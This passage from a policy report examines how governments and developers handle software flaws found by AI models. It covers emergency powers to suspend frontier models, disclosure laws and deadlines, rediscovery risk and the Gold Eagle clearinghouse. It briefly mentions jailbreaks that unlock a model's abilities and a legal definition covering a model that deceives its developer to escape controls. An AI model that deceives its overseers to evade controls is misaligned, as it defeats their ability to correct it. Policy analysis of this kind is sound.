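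| Court order (Anthropic's draft) | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophic harm | When the judge rules; accounts mention no deadline | Same limit on copies already downloaded |
| Mandatory testing (both proposals) | Outside evaluators, who report to Commerce | The developer's models, records and safeguards | Regular reviews; 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Can find problems before an American developer publishes weights |
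| Duty to give defenders access (in neither proposal) | Congress sets the categories and an agency checks applicants | The applicant's role in defending important systems | Could apply from the day of release | Unnecessary once weights are public; hard to impose on a foreign developer |

### Who may stop a model, and on what grounds

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding. Each order must state its basis and what the developer has to do to end it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary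 must justify the order, and can then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

The June episode lasted 18 days, so it would have fitted inside one provisional order and the time limit would have made no difference. But Anthropic would have learned on the first day what the government thought was wrong, and would normally have had a chance to fix the problem before losing the model.

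Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before restricting a model. This would better protect developers from a mistaken or hostile official, but a dangerous model would stay available while the judge considered the case. In comments included in thezvi's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write detailed rules. He adds that this might make sense to someone who doesn't trust the executive branch to use such powers responsibly. Anthropic has some grounds for that distrust. The administration had already barred it from Pentagon work, the defense secretary publicly celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models of similar ability.

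A fast order with a quick hearing looks like the better design for a closed model. Anthropic switched off its models within hours and restored them within a day, so the harm from a mistaken order grows mainly with how long it takes to correct. But a missed jailbreak could do irreversible damage.

Both proposals set a high threshold of a risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, this harm must come from a single incident, so a model that helped criminals break into hundreds of small waterworks and clinics, one at a time, might never meet that definition. On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would not have met it either.

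The FRONTIER Act might not stop another order like the one in June. It would make its emergency power the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick based the June order on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which a future secretary could argue is a different ground. Anthropic's draft seems to close more of this gap. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only Commerce could act, and only through the court. Even so, a secretary might argue that requiring licenses for foreign users doesn't count as suspending a model.

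A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers and require developers to stay able to shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). If this bill and the FRONTIER Act both passed, Congress would have to settle which department decides.

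### Licensing and testing

An emergency order requires the government to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a licensing system requires the developer to convince an agency that the model is safe enough before releasing it. Licensing is the most reliable way to prevent a harmful release, but it only works if models can meet the standard. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of Fable 5's abilities, and it doubts that any developer can currently prevent this. An agency that insisted on perfect safeguards would therefore approve no models, including those that defenders want to use.

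There is no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The companies writing this scale are the ones an agency would regulate, so officials would need to test it themselves before relying on it.

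Mandatory testing is less drastic because a developer may release a model without the evaluator's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer must hire an evaluator that Commerce has licensed as independent of the AI industry. The evaluator can see unredacted records at any time and must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft only requires evaluators to register, and it lets developers pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Bullock still thinks its provisions on auditors' access to information are better than the FRONTIER Act's. Under either proposal, an evaluator who found weak safeguards but no imminent catastrophe could not stop the release.

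### Open-weight and foreign models

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts publishing a model's weights as a significant change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The act's emergency power covers a developer's own work with its model, but does not clearly cover another company that has downloaded the weights and offers the model to customers.

The bill's definition of a developer includes companies in "foreign commerce", so in theory it could apply to a Chinese company that serves American users. Fining a company with no staff or property in the United States would be difficult, and stopping it from publishing a model's weights in China would be harder. Congress could restrict American companies from hosting the model, but attackers could run it elsewhere.

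The computing threshold may also become less useful. The bill lets officials raise it by regulation but not lower it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If that continues, in two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations today using about an eighth as many, and the Act would not cover the new model.

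### A duty to keep defenders supplied

A law could require developers to offer their strongest cyber models to certain defenders, such as national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and the maintainers of widely used software. Officials would then check whether an applicant belongs to one of these groups, rather than approving customers one at a time. This would help a grid operator that a developer has turned away without explanation.

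The main objection is that each additional user is another possible source of leaks, and that the developer would have to serve organisations it might consider careless. The law could let the developer refuse applicants that fail published security requirements. Those applicants could then appeal to someone outside the company.

Congress could also start with a narrower amendment to the FRONTIER Act, requiring every emergency order to state which defenders keep access to the model, including those in allied countries, or explain why none can. The Act already lets the Secretary restrict a model without suspending it completely, so an order could leave defenders with access. The amendment would have applied to the two weeks in June when Anthropic's customers had no access to Mythos 5, and it would not require the government to run a permanent access program.

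## Rules on who must be told about a flaw, and when

Even when access to a model is limited, somebody still has to warn the companies that can fix the flaws it has already found, and operators need to know which of their systems are at risk. Existing laws impose four duties that are easy to confuse. A finder may have to tell a vendor about a flaw, and a vendor may have to tell a government about a flaw in its own product. An operator may have to report an attack on its systems. An AI developer may have to report a safety incident involving its own model.

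Hardly any of these rules apply to a developer whose model finds a flaw in someone else's software. The main exception is a narrow rule in EU law that takes effect in December 2027. Anthropic has reported thousands of such flaws voluntarily.

| Duty | Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder tells vendor | No general law in the US or EU; finders set their own policies | A confirmed flaw | Custom gives the vendor 90 days before publication | None |
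| Vendor tells government | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers are exploiting the flaw | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| Vendor tells government | China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Any flaw in the vendor's own product | Two days | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |
| Operator reports attack | EU NIS2 directive | A significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most essential operators |
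| AI developer reports incident | California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| AI developer reports incident | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### What vendors must tell governments

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly every product with software that connects to a network, including routers, payment terminals and factory controllers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting. They file reports on a web platform that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, launched that day (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). Each report goes to ENISA and to one country's incident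 response team, which forwards it to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer has to report a flaw to the EU only once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Without such evidence, reports from an AI developer would not trigger this duty, however many there were or however serious the flaws.

The duty covers products of any age, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. This matters for infrastructure, where equipment often outlives its support. A manufacturer that learns of attacks on a twenty-year-old pump controller must report them, though it doesn't have to write a patch. It must also tell affected users how to protect themselves, and if it doesn't, the national team may. For a small waterworks, that advice is probably the most useful part of the law.

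Lawyers disagree about when the fines begin. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) told manufacturers that authorities could enforce the reporting duty from its first day, while Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VII* gives 11 December 2027 as the date for penalties. The Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, supports the later date, because it brings forward only the reporting duty and the rules on the bodies that certify products. If that reading is right, a manufacturer that fails to report this winter does not risk the €15 million fine, though it does risk its reputation.

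Anyone else, including an AI developer, may voluntarily report any flaw to a national team or to ENISA. Under the Act, a voluntary report creates no extra obligations for whoever makes it. The new platform can't take voluntary reports yet, but ENISA plans to add them in a later phase.

The exception for AI developers covers flaws in components of their own products. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds such a flaw must tell whoever maintains the component. Under guidance that the European Commission finalised in July, summarised by Addleshaw Goddard, the manufacturer doesn't have to do this if the maintainer already knows or no longer exists. An app that users install counts as a product, but a service they reach only through a browser usually doesn't. So if a model found a flaw in a software library inside its developer's own desktop app, the developer would have to tell the library's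 maintainer, but it would have no such duty if the model found a flaw in a power company's control system.

Although AI developers may choose whether to report a flaw, the Act will still give their reports more force. From the same date, manufacturers must fix flaws without delay and may not put products on the market with known exploitable ones, so they can't lawfully ignore a report they receive.

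China's rule is much broader. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products have had to report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rules encourage others who find flaws to report them to the ministry too, and forbid them to share details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging program used worldwide, and told its maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation. The ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

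China's amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed heavier fines since January 2026. Mosk looked for signs that China had also tightened disclosure around the launch of Glasswing and found none. Chinese firms instead published more of their own flaws after the launch.

### What operators must report

The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators in sectors such as energy, water, health and transport to report incidents that seriously disrupt their services, cause heavy financial losses or do considerable damage to others. An operator that finds an unpatched flaw in software it runs does not have to report the flaw unless it leads to such an incident. Banks follow separate rules that require faster reporting.

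NIS2 is a directive, so each country writes its own version, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that countries differ on when the clock starts and who receives the report. In May 2026 national authorities agreed on common report forms, according to Digital Watch's *EU adopts unified cyber incident reporting templates under NIS2*. The Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of changes to EU digital law, would send reports through a single EU portal. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal leaves the NIS2 triggers and deadlines unchanged. The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October, and negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

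In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements do not apply until a final rule from CISA takes effect.

### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

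New York rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, but kept a shorter deadline. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

Finding a flaw is not an incident under the California definition, however dangerous the flaw, because nothing has happened yet. Even OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have counted, because nobody was hurt and it is doubtful that the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but not flaws that could cause such disruption.

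California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A summary might show that a model is very good at finding flaws, but a hospital would not learn from it which flaws the model had found.

Systems for reporting flaws in AI models don't fill this gap either. The 12 schemes that Longpre and colleagues surveyed take reports of problems with the AI itself, such as a chatbot leaking data or giving dangerous advice. A flaw that a chatbot finds in a router is an ordinary software flaw and should be reported to the router's maker.

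### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

No general law sets out what people who find flaws must do, so custom guides them. Federal policy mostly concerns the organisations that receive reports. Since 2020, CISA has required civilian federal agencies to publish instructions for outsiders who find flaws in government systems. When CISA coordinates a report about a vendor's product, it may disclose the flaw after 45 days if the vendor doesn't respond.

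Most private researchers give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. They threaten to publish because vendors used to leave reports unanswered for months, and the threat has always caused friction. According to Tech Brew, Google published a flaw in 2015 before Microsoft had patched it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha".

Anthropic will shorten its deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* compares the old and new deadlines.

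| Step | Until the end of 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high or critical flaw | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days after the report | 45 days |
| Publishing a flaw under attack | 7 days after the report | 7 days |
| Turning to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't answer | 30 days after the report | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details of a patched flaw | 45 days after the patch | 30 days |

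Anthropic gives two reasons for the change: models now help maintainers write fixes faster, and the company increasingly sees different people finding the same flaw. Google's *Expanding Transparency* similarly reports that its bug bounty program now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This is a count, not a rate, so part of the rise may only mean that more people are submitting reports.

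Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a patch can end the waiting period early. If a maintainer patches a serious flaw on day 20, Anthropic can announce the flaw that day and hold back the full technical details until day 50. A maintainer making progress can ask for 14 more days. The policy is vague about how much Anthropic will publish if there is no patch by day 30, which is when the amount of detail matters most.

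Anthropic told Help Net Security that it would agree a separate timeline with the vendor for flaws in critical infrastructure, in other software that is hard to deploy, and in internet protocols, where a fix requires changing the specification that every product follows. Its policy mentions none of these categories by name. It only reserves the right to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances, such as an exceptionally complex fix. The exceptions are sensible, but they have no maximum length, so a maker of hospital equipment can't tell in advance whether it will get 30 days or a year.

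The policy also excludes findings that no person has reviewed, including those from a free scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects.

Anthropic has been lenient with its existing 90-day deadline for publishing flaws. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten flaws that were past the deadline and still unpublished. Anthropic is now giving maintainers another 30 days before it publishes serious flaws that are overdue. Waiting to publish protects users while a patch is on its way, but maintainers who expect a delay have less reason to hurry.

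### How likely it is that somebody else finds the flaw

Suppose a second party has a fixed chance *r* of finding a secret flaw each day. The chance that nobody else has found it after *T* days is then close to e^(−rT), so the chance of rediscovery is about 1 − e^(−rT).

| Daily chance of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14% | 20% | 36% |
| 2% | 45% | 59% | 83% |

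These rates are illustrative, because nobody has published a measured rate for current models, and they are well above older estimates. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a private stock of flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), estimated 15 to 20% a year for the software they studied. Even 20% a year is only about 0.06% a day, or 5% over 90 days, which made waiting three months a reasonable risk.

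A high rediscovery rate is a good reason to patch quickly, but doesn't by itself justify publishing without a patch. Suppose a vendor will need 90 days to produce a patch whatever happens. If nobody else has found the flaw by day 30, the chance that someone finds it in the remaining 60 days is 26% at the lower rate and 70% at the higher one. Publishing on day 30 raises that chance to 100%. Attacks on a flaw can also increase by several orders of magnitude once it becomes public, according to 2012 research cited by Mosk.

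A short deadline therefore has to earn its keep by making vendors faster, and the same model gives a rough idea of how many must speed up. Take vendors that would patch on day 90 under the old rule. Under the new rule, some patch on day 30 and the others still take until day 90, with the flaw public for the last 60 days. Now count the average number of days on which an outsider knows of the flaw and no patch exists:

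| Daily chance of rediscovery | Old rule, patch on day 90 | New rule, patch on day 30 | New rule, patch on day 90 | Share of vendors that must speed up for the new rule to reduce exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18 days | 2 days | 62 days | 74% |
| 2% | 48 days | 7 days | 67 days | 32% |

Even these shares are probably too low. The calculation assumes that it is as bad for one outsider to know of the flaw as for the whole world to know. It also assumes that every rediscoverer is hostile, when many are researchers who will report the flaw. If only one in four is hostile, a 2% rate of rediscovery means a 0.5% rate of discovery by attackers. In the other direction, the calculation leaves out that publication lets operators disconnect a vulnerable machine or block the traffic an attack would need.

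Maintainers have been slow to patch flaws so far. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. That percentage makes maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports were recent. But Anthropic had sent 1,596 of the reports by about June, and even if all 629 patches were for those, most of them still had no known patch about five months later. Anthropic will continue to suggest a fix where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a large batch. Unless that help makes a big difference, a strict 30-day rule would expose many projects whose maintainers can't keep up.

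The deadline also begins only when Anthropic sends a report. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the flaws its models had found, and Anthropic had sent 1,862 of those to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so were duplicates of flaws already reported by others, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real ones remain unsent because it and its reviewers lack the capacity. Others can rediscover a flaw during this delay. If a flaw waits 60 days to be sent and then gets a 30-day deadline, it has been at risk for 90 days by the time the deadline expires, and the chance of rediscovery is back to 36% or 83%.

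Operators also add their own delay in installing patches. Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full details so that users have time to install it. Since a model can now build an exploit from the patch itself, this wait mostly hinders attackers without access to a good model. It does little to protect a hospital that needs six months to update its equipment.

Google has chosen a rule that is easier on slow vendors. It will automatically publish reports that earned at least $10,000 from its own bug bounty program, but not until 30 days after the flaw is fixed. This works because Google is both the vendor and the publisher. An outside finder that always waited for a fix could not pressure a vendor that never wrote one.

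### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

Government agencies also find flaws, and the United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies have five working days to declare an interest, and the interested agencies then try to agree. If they can't, a board votes. Its members include the Treasury, Homeland Security, Commerce, the Pentagon and the CIA.

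When deciding whether to disclose a flaw, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how valuable it is for intelligence, and how likely an adversary is to find it. The charter favors disclosure in most cases, and each year the board must reconsider any flaw it withholds.

A yearly review made sense when rediscovery was rare. At a rate of 0.5% a day, the chance that someone else finds a withheld flaw before the next review is 84%. If AI has raised the rate that much, the board should withhold far fewer flaws and review those it does withhold much more often.

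The charter doesn't mention AI developers, and how it applies to them depends on how the government learns of the flaw. A flaw that NSA staff find while testing a model submitted by a developer before release should go through the process like any other agency discovery. A flaw that a developer is already reporting to the vendor usually needs no decision, since the charter exempts findings that security researchers intend to disclose quickly. The difficult case is a flaw that the developer has reported only to the government. Under the charter, agreements with private partners, such as nondisclosure agreements, can limit what the government may do with a flaw, so an unpublished contract could determine whether the vendor ever learns of it.

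The process is also too small to examine thousands of findings from an AI developer one at a time. The director of national intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws through it in the 2023 fiscal year.

### Whether developers should have to tell the government first

Officials are considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, but a duty to report flaws would be a separate and much larger step. The main argument for such a duty is that a developer may know about a danger to a country's power grid, and the authorities now find out only if the developer or the vendor decides to tell them. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing before Anthropic gave members permission in May to pass on findings.

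Unlike a vendor, a government can order its own agencies to disconnect a product, and it can warn hospitals and utilities that the vendor has no record of. Early notice to the government is especially useful when no single vendor can fix the problem, as with abandoned software or a faulty protocol. Anthropic and OpenAI went to the US government first with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced on 5 December, which suggests that AI developers see the value of early notice in extreme cases.

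One objection to a duty to report every flaw is that it would put details of thousands of undisclosed flaws in one place, and the government might fail to keep them secret. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for about five years without telling Microsoft. Someone then obtained the exploit, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable unpatched machines, including many in British hospitals.

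In October 2023, while the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that rapid reports of unpatched flaws would give many government agencies a list that attackers would want to steal, and that agencies might use it for surveillance. The final law limits the damage by requiring manufacturers to report only flaws that attackers already know about. A list of flaws that only an AI model had found would be much more valuable to a thief.

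The government might also use the flaws itself. The best evidence of this comes from China. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces how the ministry that receives reports under the two-day rule shares them with other bodies, including part of the Ministry of State Security, which carries out foreign espionage. American law has no two-day rule, but a duty to report flaws to the NSA would create the same temptation.

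If Anthropic had to tell the US government about a flaw in German industrial controllers before telling their maker, the German government would have good reason to demand the same early notice from European developers. If enough countries adopted such rules, a dozen governments might learn of each flaw before anyone began to fix it.

These objections are strong enough to rule out a duty to tell the government first about every flaw, but they are much weaker against a duty to tell the vendor, which would fill the more basic gap. A law could require an AI developer to report a serious flaw to the vendor within a few days of confirming it, unless the two have agreed on a slower pace. At the same time, a civilian agency could receive the product's name, the flaw's severity and the date, without the details needed for an attack. The EU already allows something similar in particularly exceptional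 cases, in which ENISA gets only general information until the national team releases the full report.

The agency would get the full details only if the vendor didn't respond, if attacks had begun, or if operators needed instructions before a patch was ready. The law would have to bar intelligence agencies from using anything they learned this way. Without that ban, a developer might reasonably conclude that reporting a flaw made it more likely to be exploited.

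Officials could check compliance without collecting details of the flaws. Anthropic already publishes a dated hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report, and the list had 7,349 entries in early November. An auditor with access to the underlying records could compare the date reviewers confirmed each flaw with the date the maintainer learned of it, and publish the delays.

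## A federal clearinghouse for reported flaws

Telling vendors about flaws sooner helps only if they can keep up with the reports. Several finders often report the same flaw, somebody has to check each report, and a maintainer who receives fifty reports may not know which flaw to fix first. A clearinghouse takes over some of this work by collecting reports from many finders, checking them, removing duplicates and coordinating the fixes.

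The US government announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. Section 2(d) of the June executive order had given the Treasury 30 days to set it up, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse was to keep organisations from scanning the same code twice, find and validate flaws, decide which ones to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

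### What the White House promised and what CISA described

In *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the White House promised a system to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". It said Gold Eagle was already collecting and ranking reports from many industries. According to Smalley's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* in The Record, a senior official told reporters on a press call that engineers from industry and government would sort and fix the flaws, and that closed models such as Mythos would help look for more. The administrators were still building a way to share the details without leaking them.

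CISA's fact sheet of 14 August describes a smaller plan. It defines Gold Eagle as "a software capability" for the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication" of reports on flaws found with AI, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA presents it as an addition to private organisations' existing work and as an extra channel alongside the agency's current disclosure program. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that Gold Eagle should get validated information to vendors and operators faster. None of these accounts mentions the engineers who were going to fix the flaws.

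The White House released no count of reports or patches at the launch and did not name the participating companies, though Anthropic has said it would take part. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much the program would achieve. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has worked on vulnerability disclosure for decades, told the publication that officials needed to record a baseline immediately. Otherwise, she said, "nobody will ever know if this helped". A useful baseline would include how long it takes an analyst to read a report after it is submitted, and how long the vendor then takes to release a patch.

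According to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), Trump removed Sean Cairncross, who had presented Gold Eagle to the press, as national cyber director in November. Jay Clayton, who already leads the White House's AI task force, is filling in. Trump has nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the permanent replacement.

### The route of a report

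Suppose a security company uses an AI model to find a flaw in a controller that opens and closes valves at waterworks. The company could tell the manufacturer directly, as most finders do. If it reports the flaw to Gold Eagle instead, Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw appears to be real and looks for earlier reports of it.

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle forwards only selected reports to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an older, separate system. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, built and operates VINCE. The center has coordinated disclosures since 1988, and did so by email until 2020. CISA runs its own disclosure program through VINCE. Finders whose reports don't involve AI can keep using VINCE directly.

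Human analysts do much of the work on each report. According to slides in Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), CISA's analysts search existing CVE records and old cases to make sure the flaw is new, open a case, put the finder in touch with the vendor, and then ask the vendor to confirm the finding. If the technical impact is unclear, a laboratory can assess it. CISA and the CERT Coordination Center rank flaws by urgency, using a shared method that does not assign numerical scores.

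The controller's manufacturer then has to write a patch. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which also covers medical devices and industrial equipment, CISA aims to publish at the same time as the manufacturer and the finder, so that users get clear instructions when they learn of the flaw. After that, each waterworks has to install the patch.

Gold Eagle's software can speed up the steps before the vendor gets involved. It can't write a manufacturer's firmware or shut down a pump for maintenance, and the order gives the clearinghouse no power to make anyone else do either. CISA can require civilian federal agencies to install a patch, but it had that power before Gold Eagle existed.

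Removing duplicate reports also takes judgment. One finder may report that a program crashes when it opens a certain file, and another that an attacker can read the program's memory, when both problems come from the same line of code. Comparing hashes like the ones Anthropic publishes would not reveal the match, because differently worded reports produce different hashes. The clearinghouse therefore needs the readable details of every unpatched flaw in its queue.

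### Why the queue keeps growing

Few of the flaws found in Anthropic's scan of open-source software get to the end of this process. These are the counts for high and critical flaws from the company's 22 May update.

| Stage | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged the flaw | 6,202 |
| A reviewer checked it | 1,752 |
| The reviewer confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
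| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |
| They also published an advisory | 65 |

Some of the 530 reports were unreviewed because a few maintainers preferred to get the model's raw findings immediately. Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent and that it might have missed unannounced patches. Some overloaded maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

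By November, 12% of reported flaws of all severities had been patched. This percentage and the earlier one cover different mixes of flaws, so they don't show that maintainers have slowed down. But Anthropic had expected many more patches soon after May, and if those came, new reports arrived at least as fast.

Anthropic also wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had patched by then, so it leaves out the ones that were taking longest.

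Companies can move much faster when they repair their own code, because they employ the programmers and can tell them to stop other work. An outsider who finds a flaw in a volunteer's project has to persuade the volunteer to fix it. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. So a shortage of people with the time and authority to change the code seems to slow repairs more than weaknesses in the models do.

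Suppose, for illustration, that a clearinghouse receives 1,000 reports a week and 30% are duplicates. If 70% of the remaining 700 are valid, maintainers have 490 real flaws to fix each week. If they can fix only 300, the backlog grows by 190 a week and reaches 4,940 after 26 weeks. A flaw reported then would wait more than 16 weeks if maintainers worked in order of arrival.

Removing the 300 duplicates each week saves the reviewers a lot of reading, but it leaves the 4,940 unchanged because nobody was going to fix the same flaw twice. The result improves somewhat if the maintainers had been doing the reviewing themselves. If they need half an hour to reject each of the 510 duplicate or invalid reports and eight hours to fix a real flaw, a clearinghouse that rejected all 510 for them would free 255 hours a week, enough for about 32 more fixes.

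| Situation | Real flaws a week | Fixes a week | Backlog after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewers, with or without the clearinghouse | 490 | 300 | 4,940 |
| Maintainers no longer have to review reports | 490 | 332 | 4,108 |
| Maintainers get enough help to fix 190 more | 490 | 490 | 0 |
| The number of reports doubles, with no extra help | 980 | 300 | 17,680 |

The case in the last row is the most worrying because models keep getting better at finding flaws. A clearinghouse that makes reporting easier could also push a project toward that case unless someone pays for more repairs at the same time.

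Ranking can do more good than removing duplicates, even though it doesn't shorten the queue. If 50 of the 490 flaws are dangerous and maintainers always fix those first, each dangerous flaw gets a patch within about a week, and the 4,940 left over are all less serious. At a security conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization," according to Wiley Rein. This approach depends on ranking the flaws correctly, though, and attackers sometimes combine two minor flaws into a serious attack.

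### Private projects that supply repairs

Some companies have started to sell repairs. In June, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source software, launched a project called Lightwell. It addresses a common problem in banks and other large organisations. They often run an old version of a software library because a newer one would break something else, but volunteer maintainers may fix only the latest version. Adapting that fix to an older version, called backporting, is slow work that few volunteers want to do.

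According to Infosecurity Magazine, Lightwell's premium service lets customers report flaws in the exact software versions they use. Red Hat judges how serious a flaw is and whether it affects the customer's version, then writes a patch. It checks with the original project that the fix is technically acceptable, builds the corrected software on its own machines and signs it digitally so the customer can verify where it came from. The customer still has to install it.

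IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 of their engineers to the project. Early adopters include Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. By the time Red Hat opened the clearinghouse to customers generally after a pilot, it had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. That is a small number for so many engineers, but it covers only one programming language and the project's first months. The White House did not provide a count of completed repairs for Gold Eagle.

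Lightwell adds repair capacity mainly for organisations that can pay for it. Other users of a library may benefit when the original project adopts one of Red Hat's fixes, but a small hospital running an old version can't count on anyone backporting the fix.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, created Akrites to help the projects find and handle flaws. Anthropic and Microsoft are among its backers, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and it was due to begin work in September. The security company Chainguard has another program, Athena, with Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase as partners. Anthropic also supports Alpha-Omega, which helps maintainers sort through incoming reports.

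With so many coordinators, a maintainer could still get duplicate reports. Four clearinghouses could each remove the duplicates from their own queue and still send the maintainer four reports of the same flaw, each with its own deadline. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects the coordinators to need a flowchart of whom to tell and in what order. He and others in the industry hope to work with Gold Eagle, but by August the government had not explained how Gold Eagle would fit in with their projects.

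### Where a government clearinghouse could help

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were doing a great job and the government did not need to step in. He added that Congress had already given CISA the job of warning operators about flaws, and that he would rather the administration restore the agency's staff and its relationships with those operators. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, likewise asked why the government had not put the money into existing structures.

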